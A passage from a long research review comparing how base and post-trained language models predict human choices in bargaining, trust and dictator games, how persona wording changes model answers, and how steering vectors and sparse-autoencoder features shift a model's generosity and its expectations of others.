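| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 : 1 | 94 : 26 |
| Matrix games | 3,900 | 81 : 13 | 99 : 21 |
| All | 10,050 | 213 : 22 | 380 : 100 |

The ratio of nearly 10 to 1 depends on the filters, which remove many comparisons where neither model could predict much and the winner is largely a matter of luck. Without the filters, the base models still win almost four times as often as the post-trained models. Their advantage is weakest for persuasion. According to the appendix, the base advantage is statistically significant at every combination of thresholds, but the persuasion results of 40 to 28 and 39 to 28 in its table are not significant.

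The comparisons also aren't fully independent, so the tiny p-values overstate the evidence. Qwen accounts for 32 of the 120 pairs, some pairs share a model, and every model is tested on the same human decisions. But the base versions won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, including all 17 for Llama, so the result doesn't come from one developer's methods.

Base models still predicted people's choices better than post-trained models when the prompt was reworded. In bargaining and negotiation, Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a participant had decided, and the base models did better in 105 comparisons and worse in 3. The counts were 100 to 6 when the prompt described a selfish player and 98 to 4 when it described a player who values fairness. These counts don't show how much better the base models were, so the selfish description may have improved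 the post-trained models' forecasts without changing which model did better.

The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result either. Assistants usually receive a conversation marked up into turns, and base models usually receive plain text. When both models in a pair received plain text, the base models won 5.0 to 1, and when both received the conversation format, they won 5.3 to 1. These ratios are about half the main one, so giving each model its usual format did widen the gap.

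### When the game has a history

In the first round of a game, the post-trained models were ahead. The table again gives base wins first.

| Game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |

In the first round, only the bargaining result is too lopsided to explain by chance. The reversal in later rounds is clear in all three games.

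In later rounds, base models led post-trained models by the widest margins in bargaining and negotiation. Copying the participant's earlier moves can't explain this, because accepting an offer ends both games. Everyone who reaches a second decision has refused so far, so a model that copied would predict refusal every time and couldn't tell which offers people would accept. The base models probably use something else in the history, such as how the offers have changed. Copying might still help them in the prisoner's dilemma, since they are good at continuing a pattern and someone who has defected five times will probably defect again.

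Base models may be better at predicting when people become suspicious. In the persuasion game, they won 29 to 2 when the seller knew the product's quality, and so could lie about it, compared with 32 to 14 when the seller didn't know.

However, the participants weren't playing against other people. In bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, a language model played the other side under a human name, and the participants weren't told it was a model. In the matrix games, they faced fixed strategies derived from GPT-4 and knew only that the opponent might be artificial. Language models may bargain more politely or predictably than people do, so the participants might have decided differently against a human opponent.

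### Where the post-trained models won

Shapira and colleagues also tested the models on games that people played only once. The data came from *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), which used a program to generate more than 2,400 two-player games with two options each and collected over 90,000 human decisions. The post-trained models won 57 comparisons and lost 14 (4.1 to 1), and led in all twelve types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. On 1,001 choices between two gambles, they won 62 and lost 28 (2.2 to 1).

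The 4.1 to 1 ratio for the one-shot games is less reliable than the other results because of an unexplained discrepancy. The appendix lists each model's correlation with people's choices in these games, and none is above 0.16. If the usual filter of 0.3 applied, no pair should have passed it, yet 71 did.

For gambles, the winner depends on the family of models. Here are the correlations for two models of similar size.

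| | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | −0.02 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Persuasion | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Matrix games | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Gambles | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Post-training made both models' bargaining forecasts much worse. It greatly improved Llama's forecasts for gambles, but Qwen's base model already predicted these well, and post-training slightly reduced its accuracy. The base version predicted gambles better in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs and the post-trained version in 8, with 3 tied to two decimals. Post-trained models' overall lead on gambles therefore comes from the other model families.

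### Does post-training pull forecasts towards norms?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a "normative bias": they predict what people approve of instead of what people do. On this view, post-trained models do well in one-shot games and gambles because people there behave roughly as theory says they should, and badly in long games because people bluff and retaliate. The researchers point to a formula for the ideal result of training on human feedback,

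$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability for an answer $x$, $r(x)$ is the score that answer earns (not a correlation here), and $\beta$ sets how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model expects 70% of players to forgive a betrayal and 30% to retaliate, and forgiving scores one point more. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the weight of forgiving by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability from 70% to about 95%. Retaliation nearly disappears from the forecast, although almost a third of players would retaliate.

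This would explain why a model might predict that people will be kinder than they are. But the formula applies only if a preference learned from replies carries over to predictions. Raters mostly compare a chatbot's replies to users, not its predictions of moves in a bargaining game.

The explanation also uses "norm" for two different things. One is the cooperation and fairness that raters are supposed to reward, and the other is the Nash equilibrium, which Shapira and colleagues used as the benchmark in the one-shot games. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.41 for the post-trained models' forecasts and 0.28 for the base models'. In a prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, so forecasts that move towards it aren't moving towards cooperation. They do resemble GPT-4o's forecasts for gambles, which overestimated how well people calculate.

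To show that forecasts are biased towards approved behaviour, the researchers would need to report the direction of the errors, for example that post-trained models expected more cooperation than there was. They report correlations, which don't reveal whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, so the 213 wins don't show that base models expect a realistic amount of selfishness.

Other research also suggests that post-training doesn't shift every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of models on situations where cultural norms conflict with personal preferences. After post-training, Llama was much more willing to put the preference first and Qwen slightly more willing, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norm. Developers evidently teach different priorities, so describing the effect as a single "normative bias" is too simple.

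A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve morality, would also fit most of the results. Post-training may teach a model to read a self-contained question carefully and compare the payoffs, which helps with a gamble, while making it less sensitive to a long record of someone else's behaviour. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### A base model has no choice of its own

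Forecast questions and choice questions are clearly different for an assistant, which developers have trained to answer as a particular character. For a base model, though, a choice question is a kind of forecast question. Given the text "You have 10 dollars. How much do you give?", the model estimates what words would come next in a document that begins this way. The "you" is whoever the document seems to be about, such as a participant in an experiment, and the model has to infer who that is.

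When a prompt describes Alice's position and asks for her decision, a base model predicts it, but a post-trained assistant may answer with what it would do in her place. Some of the base models' 213 wins could therefore come from comparing a prediction with the assistant's own choice. Telling the models to predict what a participant had decided was a good control for this, and the base models still won almost every time. But the control isn't conclusive, because an assistant may need more than one word to give a proper prediction.

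A base model's forecast of human behaviour can also be biased, because it depends on what sort of document the prompt resembles. An unfinished line of code, for example, might resemble the log of a computer program more than a record of people bargaining. Recent base models were probably also trained on many chatbot conversations from the web, so they may continue some prompts the way an assistant would.

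### Letting assistants state percentages

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data, including moral dilemmas, gambles and opinion surveys. It used the method that suited each kind of model, reading base models' predictions from their probabilities and asking post-trained models to write out percentages, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B. In the paper's own checks, post-trained models forecast substantially better with written percentages than through their probabilities.

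The score compares a model's forecast with a guess that spreads people equally over the options. In simplified form,

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{d(\text{people}, \text{forecast})}{d(\text{people}, \text{equal spread})}\right),$$

where $d$ is the share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train so that it kills two people instead of five, and a model forecasts 90%. The forecast is 10 points off and an equal spread is 30 points off, so the model scores 67. Unlike a correlation, this score gets worse when a forecast is too high or too low.

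| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 19.8 |

Above about 10 billion parameters, the post-trained versions generally did better. Among smaller models, the base versions tended to do better, and OLMo 2 7B scored −21.4 after post-training, far worse than predicting an equal spread of answers. The best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8, and letting it reason first didn't help. In Shapira and colleagues' games, by contrast, the base models' lead grew with size. In bargaining, their typical lead in r was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those of 14 billion or more.

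The two studies used different tasks and methods, so they don't contradict each other. No question in SimBench depends on earlier moves, and Shapira and colleagues would also expect post-trained models to do well on such questions. But Shapira and colleagues only read the models' probabilities, which Hu and colleagues found works worse for post-trained models. Asking the post-trained models to state percentages for the 10,050 decisions would show how much of the base models' lead comes from the method.

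Hu and colleagues also found that post-training improved predictions when most people gave the same answer and worsened them when people were divided. They explained that post-training makes models better at following instructions, but also makes them spread their forecasts over too few answers. People's choices in the dictator game are clearly divided, so this finding suggests that post-training should worsen forecasts of that game.

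### Opinion surveys

Comparisons of base and post-trained models began with surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public. Shapira and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on human feedback narrows a model's opinions towards those of particular groups.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or people on low incomes, had answered about 500 questions on contentious subjects. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answers, where lower is better. Predicting that answers would be spread equally over the options scored 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same respondents scored 0.031.

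| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After training on survey answers | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

The two Llama 2 base models did barely better than spreading probability equally across the answers, so base models don't automatically predict people's opinions well. Naming a group in the prompt also didn't properly adjust the forecasts of Llama 2 7B, the base model tested this way, to that group. The chat version of the same model did even worse because it put most of its probability on a single letter, such as A. This may reflect how it answers multiple-choice questions rather than a wrong prediction about Americans, which is another reason to be cautious about reading probabilities from assistants.

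Suh and colleagues then trained the base models on 3,229 other survey questions. They trained each model to predict the percentage of each group that gave each answer, so a model that named only the most popular answer did badly. Forecasts improved for every group, and also for age groups that the training data had left out. More data would probably help further, and the researchers estimate from the trend that 25 times as many questions would reduce Mistral 7B's error to about 0.07.

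### Training on what people chose

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) similarly trained Llama 3.1 70B on human behaviour. They used Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made over 10 million choices. Each experiment became a text that records the instructions and one participant's choices in order. They trained the model to predict only the words that record a choice, and adjusted only newly added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

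Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each participant's actual choice. Centaur averaged 0.44, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%. The original Llama averaged 0.58 (56%), and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks averaged 0.56 (57%). The score also penalises a model for getting the overall frequency of a choice wrong. For example, a model that predicts that 90% of people will cooperate receives a large penalty for each person who defects.

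Centaur kept its lead in experiments outside its training data, including some on moral decisions and economic games. In one earlier study, people guessed the moves of a human or an artificial player in four economic games. Like those people, Centaur predicted the human player's moves much more accurately (64% correct) than the artificial player's (35%).

Training on 210 social-science studies had also brought a Qwen model's simulated answers closer to people's. So further training doesn't have to make a model's forecasts worse. The effect depends on whether the training rewards the answers people like or the choices people made.

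A model trained this way can still fail in a new situation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that predicts human behaviour therefore shares the mechanisms of human thought, and argues that evaluating such a model requires a close look at its training data. A model can forecast choices without sharing those mechanisms as long as new cases resemble the ones it was trained on. But even a small change can cause errors, as it did for Centaur on moral scenarios with one changed word.

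### Giving, cheating and helping

No published study appears to have compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict how much people give, how often they cheat or whether they help a stranger. The closest result is for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where Shapira and colleagues' base models were the better predictors by 93 to 23 in rounds 4 to 7 and by 92 to 27 in the last three rounds. The post-trained models led 20 to 12 in the first three rounds, which could be chance.

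*Social Priors* (2026) trained models to be more prosocial or more antisocial and then had them play a trust game. An OLMo model originally sent an unfamiliar person $2.30. It sent $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training, but the antisocial version expected slightly more money back than the prosocial one ($13.20 against $12.60). In a Qwen model, prosocial training raised both the amount sent and the amount expected back. The training also seems to have affected giving in a version of the dictator game, where the recipient cannot repay the gift.

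Training changed what OLMo does far more than what it expects of others, which fits the weaker form of the hypothesis. The Qwen result fits the stronger form, in which training also changes the forecasts. But the researchers deliberately trained the models in opposite directions, so neither result shows how much a developer's ordinary post-training changes a model's forecasts of generosity.

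## How the wording changes the answer: "you", "people" and assigned characters

Like training, a sentence at the top of the prompt can change what a model chooses. A model told that it is a retired teacher may send a stranger more money than one told that it is a ruthless trader. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for people rely on this effect. They also want a model's predictions about retired teachers to match its choices when it plays one. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether such predictions and choices match.

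### Predict the character, then play it

The study used three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. It also used 50 characters described by details such as age, education, political views and personality. Each model played the characters as trustors with 10 dollars, before the trustee had acted. Each model also predicted how nine traits would affect trust.

The main measure of consistency compares two rankings. Suppose a model says that people aged 30–44 are the most trusting, followed by those aged 45–64, 18–29 and over 65. When it plays the characters, the 18–29 group sends more than the 45–64 group, and the rest is as predicted. Two groups are each one place out, so the Spearman correlation is

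$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (1 + 1)}{4 \times 15} = 0.8,$$

where $d$ is how many places a group has moved and $n$ is the number of groups.

The other measure compares how much a trait matters in the model's forecast with how much it matters in the characters' play. In one forecast printed in the paper, extreme liberals send 6.50 dollars on average, slight liberals 5.50, slight conservatives 4.50 and extreme conservatives 3.50. The variance between these averages is 1.25, and the model predicted a variance of about 4.1 within the groups. Political views would then account for 1.25 / (1.25 + 4.1), or about 23%, of the variation in what people send. Mannekote and colleagues calculated the same share from the characters' play and recorded the difference.

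Each model's stated beliefs were collected in three ways. The table gives the median rank correlation over the nine traits, with the median gap in brackets.

| Belief asked for | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank groups by trust, no mention of the game | 0.80 (0.02) | 0.49 (0.01) | 0.80 (0.09) |
| Rank groups by trust, with the rules of the game | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.09) |
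| Estimate the dollars each group sends | 0.83 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.21) |

Explaining the game halved the correlation for two models and left it unchanged for the third. The researchers write that asking for dollar amounts gives better rankings, but in their table this holds only for Gemma, where the gain over a ranking with no mention of the game is tiny. Asking for dollar amounts also made the models exaggerate how much traits matter. All three overstated the share of variation due to openness to experience by more than 50 percentage points.

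I would not put much weight on the difference between 0.80 and 0.40, however.

 

Citizenship has only two values, so a ranking is either perfect (1) or reversed (−1), and a random ranking would score 1 half the time. With 50 characters spread over as many as six groups, one or two unusual characters can also change the order. The negative correlations for education are less likely to be due to chance, because they appeared in all three models under all three kinds of question. The study had no human participants, so even a perfectly consistent model could be wrong about people.

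### Imposing a belief and forecasting later rounds

A researcher might want to simulate a population in which older people are more generous, regardless of what the model predicts. Mannekote and colleagues tried to impose patterns like this by adding a list of beliefs to the prompt that had the model play the characters. One such belief was that highly conscientious people are more trusting than moderately conscientious ones. The list gave either the model's own ranking or an altered version of it. The first row of the table shows how closely the characters' play matched the model's own ranking without a list, and the other rows show how closely it matched the list.

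| List in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own ranking | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered ranking | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered ranking | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both Llama models followed their own beliefs more closely when these were listed in the prompt, but neither reliably followed a list of other beliefs. The researchers suggest that a prompt may not easily override what a model has already learned. That doesn't easily explain why Llama 3.1 8B followed its own list perfectly but a slightly altered one not at all, so noise may be part of the reason. Parts of the lists were also faulty. In the printed example, the line about family background describes "1s" as more trusting than "2s" without explaining the codes, so a model can't apply it to a character raised by grandparents.

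In a separate experiment, the models forecast what a character would send in each of six rounds and then played those rounds. The trustee followed a fixed rule, returning at most 1, 3 or 5 dollars no matter how much it received. For most combinations of model and trustee, forecast errors were larger in later rounds, although Llama 3.1 8B's errors stayed flat or fell slightly with the trustees that returned up to 3 or 5 dollars.

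Some of the error may come from the prompts. As printed, the forecasting prompt describes the trustee's rule, while the playing prompt gives only the history of earlier rounds. But the forecasts were poor even with the rule in the prompt. One character faced a trustee who never returned more than 1 dollar, so a trustor who wanted to make money would never send more than 1 dollar. The model forecast that he would send nothing in round 1 and 3 dollars in round 2, partly to test the trustee's trustworthiness, which was already clear from the rule.

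### One trust game, six wordings

All of these prompts concern the same decision, but they don't ask the same question. The table words one trust game in six ways.

| Wording | What the answer measures | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 10 dollars. How much do you send?" | The assistant's own choice | Treating it as a forecast about people |
| "You are a participant in an experiment. How much do you send?" | Either a participant's likely choice or the assistant's own | Assuming it must be one of the two |
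| "How much does a person send?" | A single typical amount | Losing the differences between people |
| "Of 1,000 people, how many send each amount?" | The whole distribution | Tidy categories and remembered textbook results |
| "You are a 67-year-old retired nurse. How much do you send?" | What the model associates with such people | Stereotypes and exaggerated group differences |
| "You are selfish. How much do you send?" | What the model takes "selfish" to mean | Mistaking a caricature for selfish people |

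Asking what "a person" would do can mislead even when the answer is right. Suppose four in ten trustors send all 10 dollars, three send half and three send nothing. The average is 5.50 dollars, but the most common amount is 10. A model that always answers 10 is right about the most likely choice, but a researcher who asks it 1,000 times and tallies the answers will get a population in which everyone sends everything.

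Asking about a group avoids this only if the answer format can show how its members differ. Mannekote and colleagues asked for an average and a standard deviation for groups of 100 people. Those two numbers can't distinguish a group in which everyone sends about half from one split between sending nothing and sending everything, unless the standard deviation is very large.

A model given a demographic description may get the direction of a difference right but its size wrong, as happened with the dollar estimates for openness. If the prompt says only "you", the answer may also reflect the sometimes flattering way the assistant has learned to present itself.

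### Do selfish characters match selfish people?

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, assigned characters such as "a selfless philanthropist" and "a shrewd businessperson" to three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They used three characters for each of four attitudes, plus three neutral openings ("You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and no description). The models played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma.

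| Assigned attitude | Given away as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Neutral | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The selfish dictators gave much less than the 28% that people give on average. But about a third of human dictators keep everything, so these characters were no more selfish than selfish people. Even the neutral characters gave less than people do, perhaps because the instructions said the object was to earn money for yourself.

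In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% looks far too cooperative for a selfish character, but repeated games can reward cooperation. Each player earned 5 dollars if both cooperated and 3 if both defected, and a lone defector earned 7 while the cooperator got nothing. Two of the four partners played tit for tat, which means copying the player's previous move, and one of these opened by cooperating. Against that partner, cooperating five times and defecting in the last round earns

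$$5 \times 5 + 7 = 32, \qquad \text{while always defecting earns} \qquad 7 + 5 \times 3 = 22.$$

The same plan is best against the tit-for-tat partner who opened by defecting (27 dollars against 18). Of the other two partners, one always cooperated and one always defected, so defecting every time is best against both. A selfish player who knew all four partners' rules would cooperate in 10 of 24 rounds, or 42%.

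The selfish characters' 41% is almost exactly that, but they didn't reach it by playing well. A selfish player would have exploited both partners, yet these characters cooperated more with the one who always cooperated than with the one who always defected. In the newest version, this difference was not significant by the researchers' standard.

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, assigned greedy, fair or selfless attitudes to both players in an ultimatum game with up to five rounds of offers. Six models played 2,700 games. Greedy proposers chose an opening strategy labelled greedy in 896 of 899 games, yet they ended up with only 60–64% of the money on average. The researchers had expected at least 70% and suspect that training models to be cooperative held the characters back. (A correction in October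 2026 withdrew their earlier claim that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they abandoned greedy strategies.)

The 70% is the researchers' own rule of thumb for the opening proposal, whereas the 60–64% is what proposers had after bargaining. Human proposers who can make only one offer keep about 60%. In the researchers' follow-up with four newer models, greedy proposers opened by asking for at least 70% in every condition, but they didn't always end up with that much. When fair-minded responders kept refusing, Claude Opus 4.8 settled for half in the fifth and last round, when the alternative was nothing. Against selfless responders, it got about 90% immediately. Yadav and colleagues treat the even splits as a failure to stay in character, but a greedy person might well have settled for half too.

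When Claude Opus 4.8 played both sides as selfless characters without a reasoning step, the proposer offered all 10 dollars, and the responder refused the offer four times before accepting it in the last round.

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had language models play a conversational version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players talk and then each choose to split or steal. Each gets 3 points if both split and 1 if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Four small open models played as 20 Portuguese characters, including a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit, against GPT-4.1 mini for 15 rounds. Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one stole while the other split in fewer than 11%.

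Characters described as self-interested stole more than kind ones but still mostly split. The group labelled "analytical" split least, but it had only two characters, one defined by his love of risk. The study had no human players for comparison, and the partner had no set strategy, so the splitting could reflect kindness, prudence or GPT-4.1 mini's influence.

Even when told to be purely self-interested, GPT-4o returned cooperation far more often than people do in Lu and colleagues' games. This is still the clearest case of a selfish character being less selfish than people. GPT-3.5, however, readily acted selfishly in the dictator game. How well a selfish character works depends on the model and the game, so a researcher has to check it for both.

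### Is there a default choice at all?

Phelps and Russell argue that a language model has no behaviour of its own and that each prompt calls up one of many possible characters. The "helpful assistant" is another of these characters, which developers often set up with text that users never see. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask what a model chooses without specifying the wording of the prompt.

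Their own data partly support this. They randomly varied details of the prompts, such as capitalization and the labels and order of the options. Prompts that assigned the same attitude still produced very different amounts of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. According to their statistical model, if the average prompt produced 50% cooperation, a prompt one standard deviation above it would produce about 73%. Changing the instructions in Lu and colleagues' games had an even larger effect on how GPT-4o treated defectors.

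But the order of the attitudes was much more stable than the level of cooperation. In all three versions of GPT-3.5, selfish and competitive dictators gave less than neutral ones, who gave less than cooperative and altruistic ones. This mostly shows that the models understood the descriptions. Giving different models the same descriptions provides better evidence of a default. In Leon and colleagues' game, phi4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, whichever character they were playing, while the two Gemma models varied their strategies. All four had the same characters and partner, so the difference must come largely from the models. The advantage of base models over post-trained ones also held under several rewordings across 120 pairs.

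A model's default choice is therefore better described as a range than as a single answer. A researcher could ask the same question in 30 neutral wordings and report the average and the spread. If a model gave away half its money under nearly all of them, half could reasonably be called its default. If its gifts ranged from nothing to everything, the average would depend as much on which wordings the researcher chose as on the model.

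## Whether knowledge of human conduct is stored apart from the model's own tendencies

Giving a model a selfish character changes how much it gives away, but it doesn't show how the model's own giving relates to what it knows about people. A model could store the two separately, in which case it could become stingy and still know how generous people are. Or it could use a single estimate of how much money is given and adjust it depending on whom the question is about. Training such a model to be kinder would also make it predict that people are kinder than they are.

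Researchers could test this by intervening inside the model to change how much it gives, then checking whether its prediction of how much other people give stays the same. They would also try the reverse. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about brain injuries. If one patient understands speech but can't produce it, and another produces speech but can't understand it, the two abilities probably depend on partly separate systems. This pattern is called a double dissociation.

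### One estimate can give two answers

Models often answer forecast questions and choice questions very differently, but this isn't evidence of separate stores. A thermometer with two scales reads 20 and 68 at the same moment, and it has only one column of liquid. Suppose a model has a single internal estimate $m$ of how much a dictator gives, in percent, and the question only determines what it adds or subtracts:

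$$\text{own gift} = m + 8, \qquad \text{forecast} = m - 2.$$

With $m = 40$, the model gives away 48% and forecasts that people will give 38%. A model that stored 48 and 38 separately would give the same answers. The two models behave differently only when someone changes a stored value. Lowering $m$ by 20 lowers both the gift and the forecast by 20 points, whereas lowering one of the separately stored values changes only one answer.

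### Reading and changing a model's activity

Llama 3.1 8B processes a prompt in 32 layers. Each token has a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, and each layer changes these numbers by adding its own output to them. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list, and steering means adding that pattern to the activations while the model answers.

To find the direction for a trait, researchers compare a model's activations on two texts that differ in that trait. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the prompt is a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. One copy of the prompt ends with the impatient answer and the other with the patient one. The difference between the activations, computed from 250 training samples, is the steering vector for impatience.

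A vector found this way may mix several things together, because many signals share the same 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites the list $\mathbf{h}$ as a sum of features from a large dictionary,

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i f_i \, \mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. "Sparse" means that nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any given text. Researchers then guess what a feature stands for, for example from the words it makes more likely. One feature in layer 23 of Llama promotes "split" and "50", and one in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0".

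### Features that change how much Llama gives

Those two features come from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, which used the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. It also used a ready-made sparse autoencoder with 64 features for each activation dimension, or about 8.4 million features over the 32 layers. The model decided how to divide 100 dollars in a dictator game, and the researchers calculated its average gift from the probabilities of its ten most likely next tokens.

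Llama gave away 46.4% when prompted as "a decision maker", 49.1% as "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% as "a selfish decision maker". The word "generous" raised giving by less than 3 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24. The features come from contrasting the generous and selfish prompts, which in practice mostly contrasts Llama's ordinary behaviour with that of a selfish character.

For each layer, the researchers subtracted the activations under the selfish prompt from those under the generous one and measured how far this difference pointed along each feature's direction. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, which used other sums of money or words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept a feature only if it was among the strongest in its layer for all nine pairs and always pointed the same way. The top 2,048 of these became the candidates, which were most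 common in the middle layers, around layer 20.

The researchers sorted the candidate features by the kinds of test question that also activate them. "System 1" features respond more to questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions, while "System 2" features respond more to questions that take several steps, such as arithmetic problems. The names come from a theory of fast and slow human thinking, but the researchers don't claim that Llama thinks in two ways.

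To test whether the features affect the gift or are only correlated with it, they used activation patching. They ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features, and only those, with the values from the selfish run. Patching the 328 System 2 features cut the average gift by 10.3 points, a little over a third of the 27-point gap between the two characters. Patching the 327 System 1 features cut it by 1.0 point, and patching randomly chosen unclassified features cut it by 0.6.

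The System 2 features may matter because they promote particular numbers, rather than because they reflect deliberation. A feature that promotes "50" or "0" would be likely to respond to arithmetic problems and to change an answer that consists of a single number.

Patching needs a matching run to copy from. For a more general tool, the researchers added up the feature differences into a steering vector for each layer and applied it with the neutral prompt:

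$$\mathbf{f} = \sum_i \Delta f_i \, \mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{f}.$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is how much more active feature $i$ is under the generous prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Positive values of $\alpha$ moved the model's gift towards an equal split, and negative values moved it towards nothing. The vector was found using only dictator games, but it also steered the model in other games. As the investor in a trust game, Llama sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with $\alpha = 1$ and 2.8% with $\alpha = -1$.

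### What the vector might stand for

The features affect Llama's choices, but the researchers never asked it to predict what people would do, so these results don't show whether the features also affect its predictions. The researchers made the vector by contrasting two described characters, so it could represent how selfish the model itself is or how selfish whoever the prompt describes is. In the second case, steering would also change the model's predictions about people. Steering still worked with the neutral prompt, which assigned no character, so the vector affects the model's default behaviour, but this fits both interpretations.

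In several of the other games, Llama's predictions about the other players may also have affected its choices. For example, it sent far less as investor in the trust game than it gave away as dictator, even though an investor may get some of the money back. It may have predicted a small return. If so, steering could have raised the investment by making the model more generous, by making it predict a larger return, or both.

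Results from the ultimatum game suggest that the vector captures more than kindness. With positive steering, Llama offered more as proposer, but it also raised the minimum it would accept as responder. A preference for equal shares explains that higher minimum better than kindness does.

The researchers also tested whether the vector merely shifts numerical answers, whatever the question, by steering Llama while it answered three short maths puzzles. The answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has only one correct answer, and a vector that pulls answers towards 50 or 0 when several are plausible might not change these.

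Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, steered the same model in a dictator game with 20 dollars. The prompts varied the dictator's gender and age, whether the dictator could take money as well as give it, and whether the two players would meet afterwards. In 571 of 1,000 trials, the model correctly calculated how much each player would end up with. It gave nothing in 200 of these trials and half the money in the other 371. On average it gave 32.5%, well below the 46.4% in the other study.

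Ma built a vector for each variable, such as female minus male, and removed its overlap with the other variables. There was also a decision vector $\mathbf{v}_D$, the difference between activations when the model gives 10 dollars and when it gives nothing. Ma then steered with only the part of each variable's vector $\mathbf{v}_X$ that points along the decision vector:

$$\text{injected vector} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_X \cdot \mathbf{v}_D}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_D \rVert^2} \, \mathbf{v}_D.$$

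This keeps the intervention from changing the model's style or reasoning in other ways, as Ma intended. But the fraction is a single number, so at any one layer, steering "gender" and steering "age" add the same vector in different amounts. Ma reports that this steering can substantially change how the variables relate to the gift, but it doesn't isolate what the model associates with women or with older people. Ma, too, measured only the amount transferred.

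### Steering what a model expects of others

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to the test described at the start. Sun and Zhang used two kinds of vector with Qwen 2.5 7B. For the altruism vector, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to be either self-sacrificing or self-interested. For the expectation vector, they told it to be either optimistic or sceptical about other people's generosity.

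The altruism vector changed the model's own choices. As dictator, the model gave away 15 dollars out of 100 without steering and up to 55 dollars at a strength of 3. Steering the other way worked less well, since the gifts rose again below a strength of −2. Reversing an altruism vector therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more selfish.

Sun and Zhang then rewrote the games so that the model had to predict what its partner, "Agent 2", would give it. The expectation vector changed these predictions more than the altruism vector did, and more consistently in the intended direction. They conclude that the model's representations of its own behaviour and of other agents' behaviour are "partially distinct".

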